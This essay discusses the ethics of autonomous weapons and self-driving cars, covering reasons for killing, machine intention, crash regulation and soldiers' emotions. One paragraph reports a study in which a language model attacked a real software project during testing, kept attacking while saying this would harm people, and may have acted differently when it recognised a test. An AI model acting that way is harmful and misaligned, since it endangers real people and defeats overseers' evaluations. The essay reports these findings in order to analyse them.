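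Purves and colleagues also need to link poor judgment to impermissible killing. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A weapon might get the facts wrong, for example by failing to notice a child, get the facts right but the morality wrong, or make the right decision but carry it out badly, for example by firing too late. They accept that machines may come to make fewer factual and practical mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgment that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Few people would prefer the soldier merely because he judges for himself.

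### The sociopath and the racist

In their second argument, Purves and colleagues therefore assume that the weapon is perfectly accurate. They argue that even if it attacked only the right people, it would not attack them for the right reasons. On one common account, to act for a reason is to act on a belief and a desire. On others, the agent must also take some fact to count in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine can do neither, and that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons.

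They support the second claim with two imaginary soldiers. The sociopathic soldier doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. His country is fighting a just war of self-defence, and he joins up, perhaps because he likes following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers, never deliberately attacks civilians, and keeps the harm to bystanders within what the rules allow. The racist soldier fights in the same kind of just war and obeys the same rules. He joins because the invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates, and his hatred is his reason for every killing.

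Most people would be troubled by an army that chose to deploy racists or sociopaths. Purves and colleagues conclude that an army should be equally troubled about autonomous weapons, which resemble the sociopath. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but regrettably letting in a few is different from having a policy of sending large numbers of them to war, and buying a fleet of autonomous weapons is a policy. Purves and colleagues make a similar point about racism, with the Confederacy in mind. If a state deliberately recruited racists to fight, nobody could dismiss the soldiers' motives as a private matter.

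Thomson and Scanlon can account for much of this. The racist is a bad man, and his hatred is a good predictor of what he will do when nobody is watching. But if he attacks only soldiers whom anyone in his place could permissibly attack, his killings are permissible. To resist this conclusion, Purves and colleagues would need to show that some of his killings are wrong. Their cases show only that people object to deploying him, which is a separate act by someone else.

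The two soldiers also differ in that the racist acts for a terrible reason, while the sociopath only lacks a good one. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue against the objection. Real soldiers often act for the right reasons but sometimes act from hatred or revenge, whereas a weapon that cannot act for reasons cannot act for bad ones. The paper concludes that armies should prefer the weapon to ordinary troops, and that only ideal soldiers would be preferable to it because of their reasons for acting.

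That conclusion depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 soldiers kill to protect people and 10 kill out of hatred. If each good reason counts as 1, no reason as 0 and each hateful reason as −*k*, the soldiers total 90 − 10*k* and 100 weapons total 0. The weapons score higher only if *k* is greater than 9. The imperfection of soldiers does not by itself establish that hateful killing is that bad, though someone might well think it is.

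### Cars, mines and the concession

A driverless car cannot act for the right reasons either, and it may have to choose between a passenger and a cyclist. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) reports two replies from Purves and colleagues. The first is that cars have the peaceful purpose of carrying people safely, while autonomous weapons exist to make life-and-death choices. The second is that the weapons would make such choices all the time, while cars seldom do.

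Dombrovszki doubts that either difference between the weapons and cars matters much. In a just war, an army uses weapons to protect innocent people and restore peace, so their purpose can be good too. As for frequency, he thinks only accidental killings of civilians should count, since enemy combatants are legitimate targets, and by that measure weapons do only slightly worse than cars. His reply about frequency misses the objection, because Purves and colleagues think even the killing of a legitimate target must be for the right reasons. Still, frequency alone can't justify treating weapons differently from cars. If each choice made without the right reasons is objectionable, a million cars that each make one such choice in their lifetime raise as much of a problem as a thousand weapons that each make a thousand.

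Purves and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may also rule out driverless cars, and that perhaps no autonomous system should make such decisions. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons. But they think it could still be better overall, because it would spare the children.

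The objection is meant as only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, one that other reasons can outweigh, so an army could be justified in using them if they made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. The argument also leaves open how many lives it would be worth losing to have killings done for the right reasons. If the answer is less than one, the objection could settle the choice only when soldiers and autonomous weapons would cause the same number of deaths.

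### Whom should people entrust with killing?

Eggert's idea of moral receptiveness, which includes wanting to get a decision right, overlaps with Purves and colleagues' idea. She adds that some decisions *should* be difficult. If an officer can save fifty people only by killing the farmer, either choice involves a real loss, and a person who found the choice easy would be overlooking part of what is at stake.

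Eggert also argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments, as far as they can, only to agents who are capable of wanting to do the right thing. A society would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges, and parents have a duty to raise children who can reason about right and wrong. Similarly, she thinks that delegating moral judgments to a machine, which by its nature cannot want to do right, may be a distinct wrong. Some people lack this capacity too, and Eggert answers that they should not make these decisions either.

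This version avoids the problem with the racist soldier because it is a principle about appointing someone to kill. It could hold even if the appointee's reasons made no difference to whether each killing was permissible, so Thomson and Scanlon need not reject it.

The examples are less decisive than they seem, though. A psychopathic judge would probably be cruel or take bribes, which is reason enough not to appoint one. To test Eggert's principle, we have to imagine a psychopath who would pass the same sentences as a good judge. Some defendants would still mind, because a person facing twenty years in prison may reasonably want somebody to have taken seriously what he would lose. But he can meet his judge and argue with her, which a soldier can't do with a pilot who kills him from three miles up.

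It is also unclear to whom the duty is owed in war. Eggert mostly speaks of what members of a just society owe one another, and the mortar crew belong to a society that is attacking the officer's. Perhaps the duty is owed to everyone, as the duty not to torture is. Either way, the farmer's claim seems stronger than the crew's. Eggert leaves open exactly when receptiveness matters, but suggests that infringing an innocent person's rights to prevent a greater evil is among the most important cases. Attacking an isolated mortar lies somewhere between that and a task like sorting recycling, since it ends several lives but may require little moral weighing.

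### Are the officer's reasons enough?

The obvious reply to both arguments is that the officer's reasons are what matter. She sends the drone to protect the town, and that explains why the crew died. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that autonomous weapons inherit their goals from people. Dombrovszki argues similarly from the chain of command. Just war theorists traditionally required those who take a state to war to have a right intention, and he thinks it is enough for commanders to have one when they give their orders. He adds that armies *want* a weapon to resemble the sociopath, since they are trying to build something that follows orders without feelings of its own.

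The sociopathic soldier is a problem for the reply that the commander's reasons are enough. His commander may also have excellent reasons, yet people are still uneasy about sending him. Someone who gives this reply has to say that the unease is mistaken, that it is really about the risk that he will misbehave, or that the sociopath differs from a drone because he is a person who ought to care. The last answer is plausible. We expect people to recognise each other's suffering, and the sociopath fails to do so, but we don't expect this of a drone.

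The reply works better for some orders than for others. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri, who argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons need not be sophisticated moral thinkers, because a conscientious commander can limit them to places where they can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. If the officer sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley where she knows there are no civilians, her reasons apply to each strike.

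Her reasons do not apply to the farmer's death in the same way if she leaves the drone to weigh his life against the mortar. A general who authorises his lieutenants to make such trade-offs is in a similar position, except that each lieutenant can have his own reason for the death he causes. So if Purves and colleagues or Eggert are right about what killing requires, their objection applies mainly to weapons that weigh lives, and much less to weapons that search for a kind of target where a person has already judged that attacking it is permissible.

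### Can a machine intend?

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine has no intentions, but machines may intend things in a modest sense. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), building on work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have served the agent at least as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. A woman who walks to a shop to buy milk intends to get milk, because she would have no reason to go if the milk were already in her fridge. The walk also wears out her shoes, but she doesn't intend that, because she would still need to go if her shoes were going to wear out anyway.

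For a weapon that maximises a score *U* and chooses to fire, the test for an outcome *O* is whether

*U*(fire) ≤ *U*(hold fire, with *O* guaranteed).

If so, the weapon fires in order to bring about *O*. (*O* may combine several effects, but must not include any that the test could do without.)

Suppose two weapons make the same strike, which destroys a factory and kills four civilians. One, the factory-seeker, gains 10 points for destroying the factory and loses 1 for each civilian killed. The other, the civilian-seeker, gains 1 point for each civilian killed and none for destroying the factory. Either weapon scores 0 if it does not fire.

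| Weapon | What would happen anyway | Score if it fires | Score if it holds fire | Does it intend this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-seeker | Nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 | – |
| Factory-seeker | The factory's destruction | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Factory-seeker | The four deaths | 6 | −4 | No |
| Civilian-seeker | Nothing | 4 | 0 | – |
| Civilian-seeker | The factory's destruction | 4 | 0 | No |
| Civilian-seeker | The four deaths | 4 | 4 | Yes |

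Both weapons fire, and their strikes would look the same on film. By this definition, though, the weapon that seeks the factory intends to destroy it and kills the civilians as a side effect, while the weapon that seeks the civilians intends their deaths.

A simpler experiment, removing the civilians, gives the same result here. The factory-seeker would still score 10 by firing, so it fires. The civilian-seeker would score nothing either way, so it holds fire if using the missile carries even a tiny penalty. But this experiment can miss an intention to kill. A weapon that scored 10 for the factory and gained 1 for each death would also fire with no civilians present, and so would look innocent. Ward and colleagues' test detects the intention. With only the deaths guaranteed, the weapon would score 14 by firing and 4 by holding fire. With only the factory's destruction guaranteed, it would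 score 14 by firing and 10 by holding fire. Holding fire does as well as firing only when both are guaranteed, so the weapon intends both together.

A weapon can intend civilian deaths even if it is penalised for them. Suppose a third weapon scores 10 if the enemy surrenders and loses 1 for each civilian killed, and that killing four civilians would bring about the surrender. It fires and scores 6. If the four were going to die anyway, the enemy would surrender anyway, and the weapon would also score 6 by holding fire. It therefore intends the deaths, as the terror bomber does. The test also gives an answer to Bennett's puzzle, since the deaths count as intended if they are how the weapon makes the enemy believe that the civilians are dead.

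If this definition of intending is right, the doctrine of double effect can apply to machines. The aircraft whose software bombed houses to end the war would have intended the deaths, even if no person did. A defender of the doctrine may object that intending harm is bad because of the attitude it expresses toward the victims, and a score expresses no attitude. Lawyers have their own tests of criminal intent and might not accept the definition either.

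This argument does not answer Purves and colleagues. The factory-seeker avoids killing civilians where it can, but only because an engineer assigned their deaths a negative value, and it does not understand why those deaths are bad. The sociopathic soldier would pass the same test if somebody docked his pay for every civilian he killed. A machine might have intentions in this sense long before it acted for good reasons or wanted to do right.

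Thomson and Scanlon would say that the two strikes are either both permissible or both impermissible, since they destroy the same factory and kill the same people. They would still tell an army not to buy the weapon that seeks out civilians, because at the next target there might be civilians and no factory. An army therefore has good reason to find out what its weapons are aiming at, whether or not intention affects permissibility.

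### Looking for the intention

Anyone can run the test on these weapons because their scores are written out. Modern targeting software learns from examples, and the goal it acquires may not be the one its designers rewarded. Suppose engineers train a network with the factory-seeker's scores on records of past raids, and every factory in the records stood among crowded houses. The network might learn to seek factories or crowded buildings. It would score well in training either way, and nobody could tell which goal it had learned by inspecting its billions of numbers.

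The engineers could instead show the weapon simulated scenes and see when it fires. But if they erase the civilians, they may also have to erase parked cars, lit windows and the warmth of people's bodies. If the weapon then doesn't fire, they won't know which of these changes stopped it. It is also hard to simulate a scene in which the civilians will die whatever the weapon does, and to be sure the weapon has registered this. And a weapon that can recognise a simulation might behave differently in one.

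After a real strike, investigators have even less evidence. Eggert imagines a weapon that destroys a factory and kills civilians nearby. The deaths were wrongful if a hacker had aimed the weapon at the civilians and it hit the factory by chance, but they may have been justified if the weapon was attacking the factory and had calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate. The wreckage would look the same in both cases. On Thomson and Scanlon's view, investigators could sometimes judge the strike without knowing which had happened, but they would still need to know before allowing the weapon to be used again.

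Asking the system what it was doing may not help, even if it can answer in plain language. The UK AI Security Institute studied a language model that had attacked a real software project during a test. Its study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked in simulated replays even where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was real did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Newer models attacked less, but the institute and Anthropic, which makes them, disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they could tell they were being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

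## Should a machine be held to the same rules as a person?

Engineers who build a driverless car or an autonomous weapon have to give it a rule for situations where someone will be hurt. They could copy the rule that applies to a person in the same position, so a car may do whatever a good driver may do. Eggert thinks this would be a mistake. She argues that people have permissions and excuses that machines lack, and that some acts may be wrong partly because a person does them.

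### One passenger, five pedestrians

A woman is riding alone in a car down a mountain road when the brakes fail. Five people are crossing ahead. The car will kill them unless it turns into a rock wall, which would kill her.

Eggert starts from the common view that nobody has to give up her life to save five strangers. This permission is agent-relative, meaning that each person may put her own life first. If a driver may do this at the wheel, perhaps engineers may program her car to do it for her.

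But refusing to save people is different from killing them. If a boulder were rolling towards the five and the driver could stop it only by parking in its path, most people would say she may refuse. When her brakes fail, her own car kills them, and she chose to take it onto the road. Few people think someone may kill five innocent strangers to stay alive. She might answer that she is only failing to turn, which seems less bad than swerving into a crowd to avoid a wall. So it is uncertain whether she may carry straight on, but fairly clear that she may not swerve into the crowd. A car programmed to protect her no matter how many others it killed would therefore go beyond what she may do herself.

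Suppose a driver may carry straight on and kill five people rather than swerve and die herself. An owner who sets her car to protect its passenger could say that she is only deciding in advance what she may decide on the road. People already buy heavy cars that protect them partly by putting others at greater risk, and few people object, up to a point. But the setting would also apply when she lends the car to a friend, who might rather die than kill five people. In a driverless taxi, the passenger would not have chosen the setting.

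Unlike a driver, a manufacturer has no life of its own to protect. At most it acts for its customers, as a bodyguard does, and a bodyguard may rescue his client first but may not use a bystander as a shield. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to favour its customers over pedestrians. A Mercedes representative once said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first.

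The *state* has to treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable, and Eggert thinks this may require it to make cars impartial. It might not, since a state can treat parents equally by letting each favour their own children. A better argument is that impartial cars could make almost everyone safer. Suppose that a town of a million people has ten crashes a year like the one on the mountain road (the figures are invented).

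| Who | Yearly risk if cars protect the passenger | Yearly risk if cars save the greater number |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all ride and walk equally | 50 in a million | 10 in a million |
| People who only ride, if they are half the town | 0 | 20 in a million |
| People who only walk, if they are the other half | 100 in a million | 0 |

If everyone rides and walks equally, everyone is safer when all cars save the greater number. But each owner would be even safer if only her car put its passenger first, so letting owners choose could lead to a result they would all vote against. This argument for impartial cars is weaker in the divided town, where some people mostly ride and others mostly walk. There, impartial cars save forty lives a year but put riders at greater risk than before. To justify them, the state has to tell riders that they must bear some risk for the sake of people on foot.

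Eggert argues that the rules for cars differ from the rules for drivers if the state must forbid cars from doing for their passengers what the passengers could permissibly do for themselves. She does not settle who should choose.

### What regulators have decided

Germany was the first country to address such cases comprehensively in law. Its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which considered a similar case in which a driver on a hillside road must go over a cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. A human driver decides for himself whether to accept death. A programmer might make the right decision for him, but someone else would then have decided whether he lives, and the commission feared that the state would end up prescribing the correct choice in such cases.

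The commission held that nobody can be obliged to sacrifice himself for others, so a passenger's safety does not automatically come second. It also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. On the mountain road, the second principle seems to favour the pedestrians, but the only way to spare them is to make the passenger die for them, which conflicts with the first.

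The commission was equally undecided about how much the number of casualties should matter. It thought that programming cars to reduce casualties could be justified if this lowered every road user's risk equally, and compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Impartial cars in the divided town would not meet that condition. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not fully agree about cases where several people are already in danger.

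According to the Library of Congress (2021), Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first. Where the system cannot avoid harming someone, the act forbids it to weigh people by characteristics such as age or sex. It neither requires nor forbids sacrificing one person to save five. A decree issued the next year, partly in response to the Mercedes remark, forbids cars to rank the protection of other people below that of their occupants.

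The European Union adopted much the same two rules in a 2022 regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, chiefly to let manufacturers sell self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, but left both rules unchanged. The rules prohibit a car from putting its passenger first, but they don't require it to sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians. A car that always braked hard and stayed in its lane would arguably comply, even though it would kill the five pedestrians on the mountain road.

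Regulators compare driverless cars with human drivers. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for these cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, proposes the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than the average driver's because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

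These standards cover how well a car drives. They do not extend to cars the permission a driver has to protect herself first, and the British draft says that cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The European rules go further and explicitly deny cars that permission. European regulators have therefore done roughly what Eggert's argument suggests about partiality.

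### Excused is not permitted

A nineteen-year-old soldier is guarding a checkpoint at night, a week after a car bomb killed two of his friends. When a car fails to slow down, he fires and kills the driver, who had missed the sign. The soldier has killed an innocent man, but many people would blame him less because he was frightened and had two seconds to decide.

Nobody can blame a robot for an act that a soldier would be excused for, so nobody can excuse the robot either. Eggert infers that weapons must not do what soldiers are merely excused for doing, and that the rules for weapons must therefore be considerably stricter than the rules for soldiers.

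The first part of this is right, but the second does not follow. Only wrong acts need an excuse, so the soldier broke a rule against shooting innocent drivers, and the robot can have the same rule. A stricter rule would have to forbid something that soldiers are permitted to do, and excused killings are not permitted.

Eggert's warning does apply to engineers who design a robot to copy what soldiers do, or what courts excuse. If they trained it on records of checkpoint shootings and treated every unpunished shooting as correct, it would learn to fire as a frightened teenage soldier does.

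It is easy to mistake a judgement about whether to punish a person for a rule that a machine should follow. In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway goods wagon heading down a mountain towards a crowded passenger train. A railway official switches the points, and the wagon kills three workers instead. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. He was considering whether to punish a man who had acted in an emergency, and an engineer could not work out from his answer how to program the points.

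The Ethics Commission said that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Courts reach such judgements afterwards by looking at the particular circumstances, so engineers cannot readily turn them into general instructions for self-driving cars. The British consultation says that where engineers use data to compare these cars with human drivers, the drivers should be sober, attentive and law-abiding.

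There are better reasons for giving weapons stricter instructions. One is that the soldier may have been defending himself. Suppose three soldiers on the just side of a war are at the checkpoint, and the approaching driver is a bomber with probability *p*. If they hold fire, three innocent people die with probability *p*. If they shoot, one innocent person dies with probability 1 − *p*. Shooting leads to fewer innocent deaths on average when

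3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/4.

If soldiers should accept more risk than civilians, and each soldier's life counts half as much here, the threshold rises to 2/5. If robots guard the checkpoint and nobody is behind them, holding fire risks only equipment, and no probability short of certainty would make shooting safer for innocent people. A robot guarding a school has people to protect, so it would be in much the same position as the soldiers. In practice, the rule will often be stricter for a robot because it often has no life to defend.

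Evidence matters similarly, since many philosophers think that what a person may do depends on what she could reasonably know. If a robot's thermal camera can show that a car contains a family, the robot should not fire, even if a soldier who sees only headlights might be permitted to.

Engineers also have reason to doubt their own work. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a machine with moral rules need not be safe, and that safety should come first when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. He points out that to be confident in such a machine, people must be confident that they chose the right rules, that training instilled them, that the machine can apply them, and that it approximates them well when it cannot apply them directly. If each of these four things is independently 95 per cent likely, the chance that all are true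 is about 81 per cent. D'Alessandro is concerned with disasters such as human extinction, but the same doubt applies to smaller harms. An army might sensibly deny a drone permission to kill one innocent person to save fifty, even if it would give a wise officer that permission, because it could not trust the drone to recognise the right cases.

### The robot on the footbridge

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless something heavy stops it. A large man is standing on a footbridge above the track, and a bystander could push him into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong.

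Eggert suggests that pushing the man is wrong partly because being killed and used makes him worse off, and partly because the act reflects something bad about the person who pushes him. If a robot pushes him instead, the second part of the wrong may be missing, because the robot has no character for the act to reflect on. Perhaps, then, it is permissible for a robot to push him. If so, it is hard to see how it could be wrong for an engineer to put the robot on the bridge, even though she would be arranging a killing that she is not permitted to carry out herself.

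Eggert calls this the problem of "perverting permissibility", meaning that delegating a forbidden act might make it allowed. She treats it as a puzzle to solve and does not recommend building the robot.

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "may". If the robot has no duties, nothing is forbidden to it, but it does not follow that it has permission, as a person might. The engineer still has her own duties, just as a person who opens a tiger's cage is not excused because the tiger has none. The remaining worry is that the killing may be less bad when a robot does it, in which case saving five lives might be enough to justify it.

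### The man's rights

Eggert suggests basing the prohibition on the victim. The man has a right not to be killed, whether by a person or a robot. In either case, pushing him kills him and uses his body to stop the trolley. On this view, the robot's lack of character doesn't affect the main reason against pushing.

She gives the example of a weapon with the rule "never kill civilians". The rule is clear and doesn't refer to the weapon's intentions. But it is too strict if killing a civilian can ever be justified as the lesser evil, since it would forbid the strike that kills the farmer in the barn and saves fifty townspeople.

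The rule also has trouble with risk. As *Absolutist AI* (2023) observes, a machine that avoids only acts that are certain to kill may take terrible risks, while one that avoids any risk of killing can hardly act at all. A designer might tell the drone to ignore risks below 1 per cent. But after a hundred strikes that each carry a risk of just under 1 per cent, the chance that it has killed at least one civilian is about 63 per cent. *Absolutist AI* also objects that such a cut-off would treat a tiny risk to one person like the same risk to a billion people. It prefers to weigh the seriousness of a possible killing by its probability. A rule of that kind is usable, but it is no longer an absolute ban.

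If only the victims' rights matter, it is also unclear why the robot should not push one man off the bridge to stop a murderer from pushing two, since fewer people's rights would be violated. Defenders of a victim-based prohibition answer that a right is a claim not to be treated in a certain way, and that the man does not lose his claim because other people have similar ones. Others think that only an agent-relative rule can explain why one must not kill to prevent more killings. Engineers could program a robot with either kind of rule. "Do not kill a civilian yourself" is no harder to write than "Minimise the number of civilians killed by anyone", and a robot can follow the first rule without having a character to protect.

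### The engineer's act

The other reply is that the engineer who puts the robot on the bridge does something wrong herself. If she had fitted the bridge with a spring that throws whoever is standing there onto the track when a trolley threatens five people, nobody would say that the spring made the killing permissible. She would have arranged to use a person to stop the trolley, and she does the same when she installs the robot, even though it is more complicated than a spring.

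Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, calls an agent's capacity to act through another "proxy agency" and considers it pervasive in social life. Someone who pays a man to push a stranger off a bridge cannot defend herself by saying that she didn't do the pushing.

This reply is convincing when the engineer knows what the robot will do. It is less convincing if she builds a general-purpose rescue robot, tells it to save as many lives as it can, and never thinks about footbridges, and the robot then pushes the man. She did not plan to use anyone, so neither her act nor the robot's has the badness of choosing to use him. She may have been careless in failing to foresee and prevent the push, but only if there is already something wrong with a robot pushing the man. The second reply cannot explain what is wrong with that without relying on the first.

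A publicly announced policy is a harder case. Suppose a city puts robots on all its footbridges to push someone off when that would stop a runaway trolley, and tells everyone. If every resident is five times as likely to be on the track as on the bridge when a trolley runs away, the policy lowers everyone's risk of death. The same argument supported impartial cars in the town where everyone rides and walks equally, and it is close to the German commission's comparison with vaccination. Anyone who accepts the argument for cars has to accept it for the robots or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

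The two cases differ in whether the machine uses the person it kills. The car on the mountain road turns to avoid the pedestrians, and it would have spared them even if its seat had been empty. The robot can save people only by using the man's body. The doctrine of double effect relies on this difference, but a theory of victims' rights could too, by holding that people have a special claim against being used. If people have that claim, the city wrongs the man even though its policy had made him safer that morning. If they do not, the robots should be allowed, and it becomes hard to say why a person should not push him too.

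### Cars, weapons and people

Eggert concludes from these cases that different machines should follow different moral principles, whereas the same principles govern a person who fights off a burglar, drives to work or serves in a war. A driverless car should minimise overall harm when a crash is unavoidable, while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who are liable to be harmed. She calls this "double divergence" because the principles for cars and weapons differ from each other and from the principles for people. She also suggests that "autonomising" harm might be a new moral category alongside doing harm and allowing it.

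One can object that Eggert compares people's basic principles with machines' operating instructions. A single set of principles would give different instructions in different circumstances. Human drivers follow traffic law and human soldiers follow rules of engagement, but nobody concludes that morality is different for soldiers. People and machines look much more alike when compared at the same level.

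Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons do not seem to need a new moral principle. Under an existing one, it is wrong to harm people who are not liable to be harmed unless this prevents a much greater harm. In ordinary traffic, nobody is liable to be killed, so a car has no legitimate targets and can only limit the harm and distribute the risks fairly. In war, some people are liable to be killed, so a weapon may attack them.

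Unusual cases support the objection. In one, three gunmen stand in the road and fire at a driverless taxi, which can save its only passenger only by driving at them. If cars must minimise deaths, the taxi should stop and let her die. That seems wrong, because the gunmen have made themselves liable to be harmed and she has not. In another case, the brakes fail on an army's driverless supply lorry in a friendly town. Nobody in the street is a legitimate target, so the lorry should do what a civilian lorry would do. In both cases the right instruction depends on who is in danger and what they have done, not on whether the vehicle is civilian or military.

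The objection also explains much of the difference between machines and people. If people may give some extra weight to their own lives, that permission does not extend to a car, which has no life of its own. The robots at the empty checkpoint have no claim to self-defence for the same reason. Eggert could reply that a principle hardly governs machines if it grants them no permission, and that engineers still cannot copy the rules people live by. She would be right about the engineers, but a regulator who took double divergence literally would write one rule for cars and another for weapons, and would then have to decide which rule covers the lorry.

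## Do human emotions restrain killing or make it worse?

The nineteen-year-old soldier at the checkpoint fired because he was frightened, and perhaps also because a bomb had killed two of his friends. A robot in his place would have felt no fear or anger, but it would also have felt no pity for the driver. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect armies to gain more from removing fear and anger than they lose from removing pity, and many critics expect the reverse. This is largely a dispute about facts, and better weapons might settle it. But some critics think a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy matters even if he seldom uses it, and more accurate weapons would not address that objection.

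### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for unemotional weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that engineers could design robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment". He thought soldiers behave badly often enough that robots could do better, though he did not expect the robots to behave perfectly.

Fear and anger lead to different wrongs. A frightened soldier shoots too soon because he could die if he waits. A robot has no life to defend, so it can wait, or even let a gunman fire first. An angry soldier hurts people who threaten nobody, such as villagers beside the road where a bomb went off. Arkin's robot would have no motive to hurt them, and it would store the law of war as a set of constraints. In his design, as Heller describes it, changing the permanent constraints would require two people's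 permission.

An army can remove much of the fear without letting a machine choose. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is in no danger, so he too can wait. Anger is harder to remove this way, because he may be watching his own side's soldiers die on the screen.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin drew on a survey of American troops in Iraq by an Army mental health team in August and September 2006, the first in its series to ask about the treatment of civilians. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reported that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.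 According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army's acting surgeon general replied that these troops had seen their friends injured and that most of them did not act on such thoughts.

Some soldiers did mistreat civilians. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) presents reports from 1,320 soldiers in 2006 and 2,195 in 2007. It also compares random samples from one brigade before and after its commanders gave it ethics training.

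| Percentage of soldiers who said they | Iraq, 2006 | Iraq, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed at civilians | 37 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36 | 34 | 36 | 59 |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 44 | 41 | 42 | 64 |

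In the 2006 survey, troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as calmer ones to say they had mistreated civilians. Boyce (2008), in *Army Announces Fifth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) Assessment*, reported that anger and misconduct were linked again the following year.

These answers are good evidence that mistreatment went well beyond a few criminals, since soldiers had little reason to invent it. The true rates may be higher, because some people hide mistreatment even on an anonymous form. But the answers do not show that anger caused it. Soldiers in heavy fighting have more to be angry about, but they also search more houses and meet more frightened civilians. The questions about conduct covered insults, property and blows, so the answers are at best indirect evidence about killing. They also come from one army in one war, in which troops moved among civilians every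 day.

Warner and colleagues tried to separate some of the possible causes. In the sample they took after the training, the best predictor of mistreatment was how much combat a soldier had seen. Once they accounted for combat, post-traumatic stress had no further predictive value. The odds of mistreatment rose by about 7% with each extra point on their 45-point scale of combat experience, so they roughly doubled with ten extra points (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Ten points is close to the gap between soldiers who spent more than twenty hours a week outside the base, who averaged 19, and the rest, who averaged 8. The analysis did not include anger, so we cannot tell from it whether combat led to mistreatment by making soldiers angry or simply by bringing them into contact with more civilians.

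The training lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Officers showed their own soldiers clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed what the characters should have done. Misconduct then fell, although the drop in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance. Soldiers were not randomly assigned to the training, and some may simply have learned which answers their commanders wanted. Still, the result is some evidence that soldiers' conduct can change. Heller argues that armies can do little to train soldiers out of their biases, but his evidence is mostly about misjudging probabilities and failing to suppress emotion. Commanders may be able to prevent some misconduct, such as wrecking a family's home for no reason, simply by telling soldiers not to do it.

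The same survey contains some evidence of restraint. Before the training, 34 of the brigade's 397 respondents said they had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. Arkin has suggested that robots working beside soldiers could also discourage such abuse by recording and reporting it.

### What stress does to a soldier's aim

Better evidence about fear comes from experiments, many of which Heller collects. In one, Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse from their superiors. This impaired their vigilance, memory and reasoning more than drunkenness or sedatives would have. In another, high anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantrymen by 20 to 40 per cent. Infantry on a realistic shooting course fired at more targets, friend or foe, under high stress.

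In one experiment, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxiety nearly doubled their rate of wrong decisions, to almost 20 per cent, and they shot about one surrendering suspect in five. Fatigue alone can also cause such errors. In another study, soldiers were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake after 49 minutes of demanding mental work.

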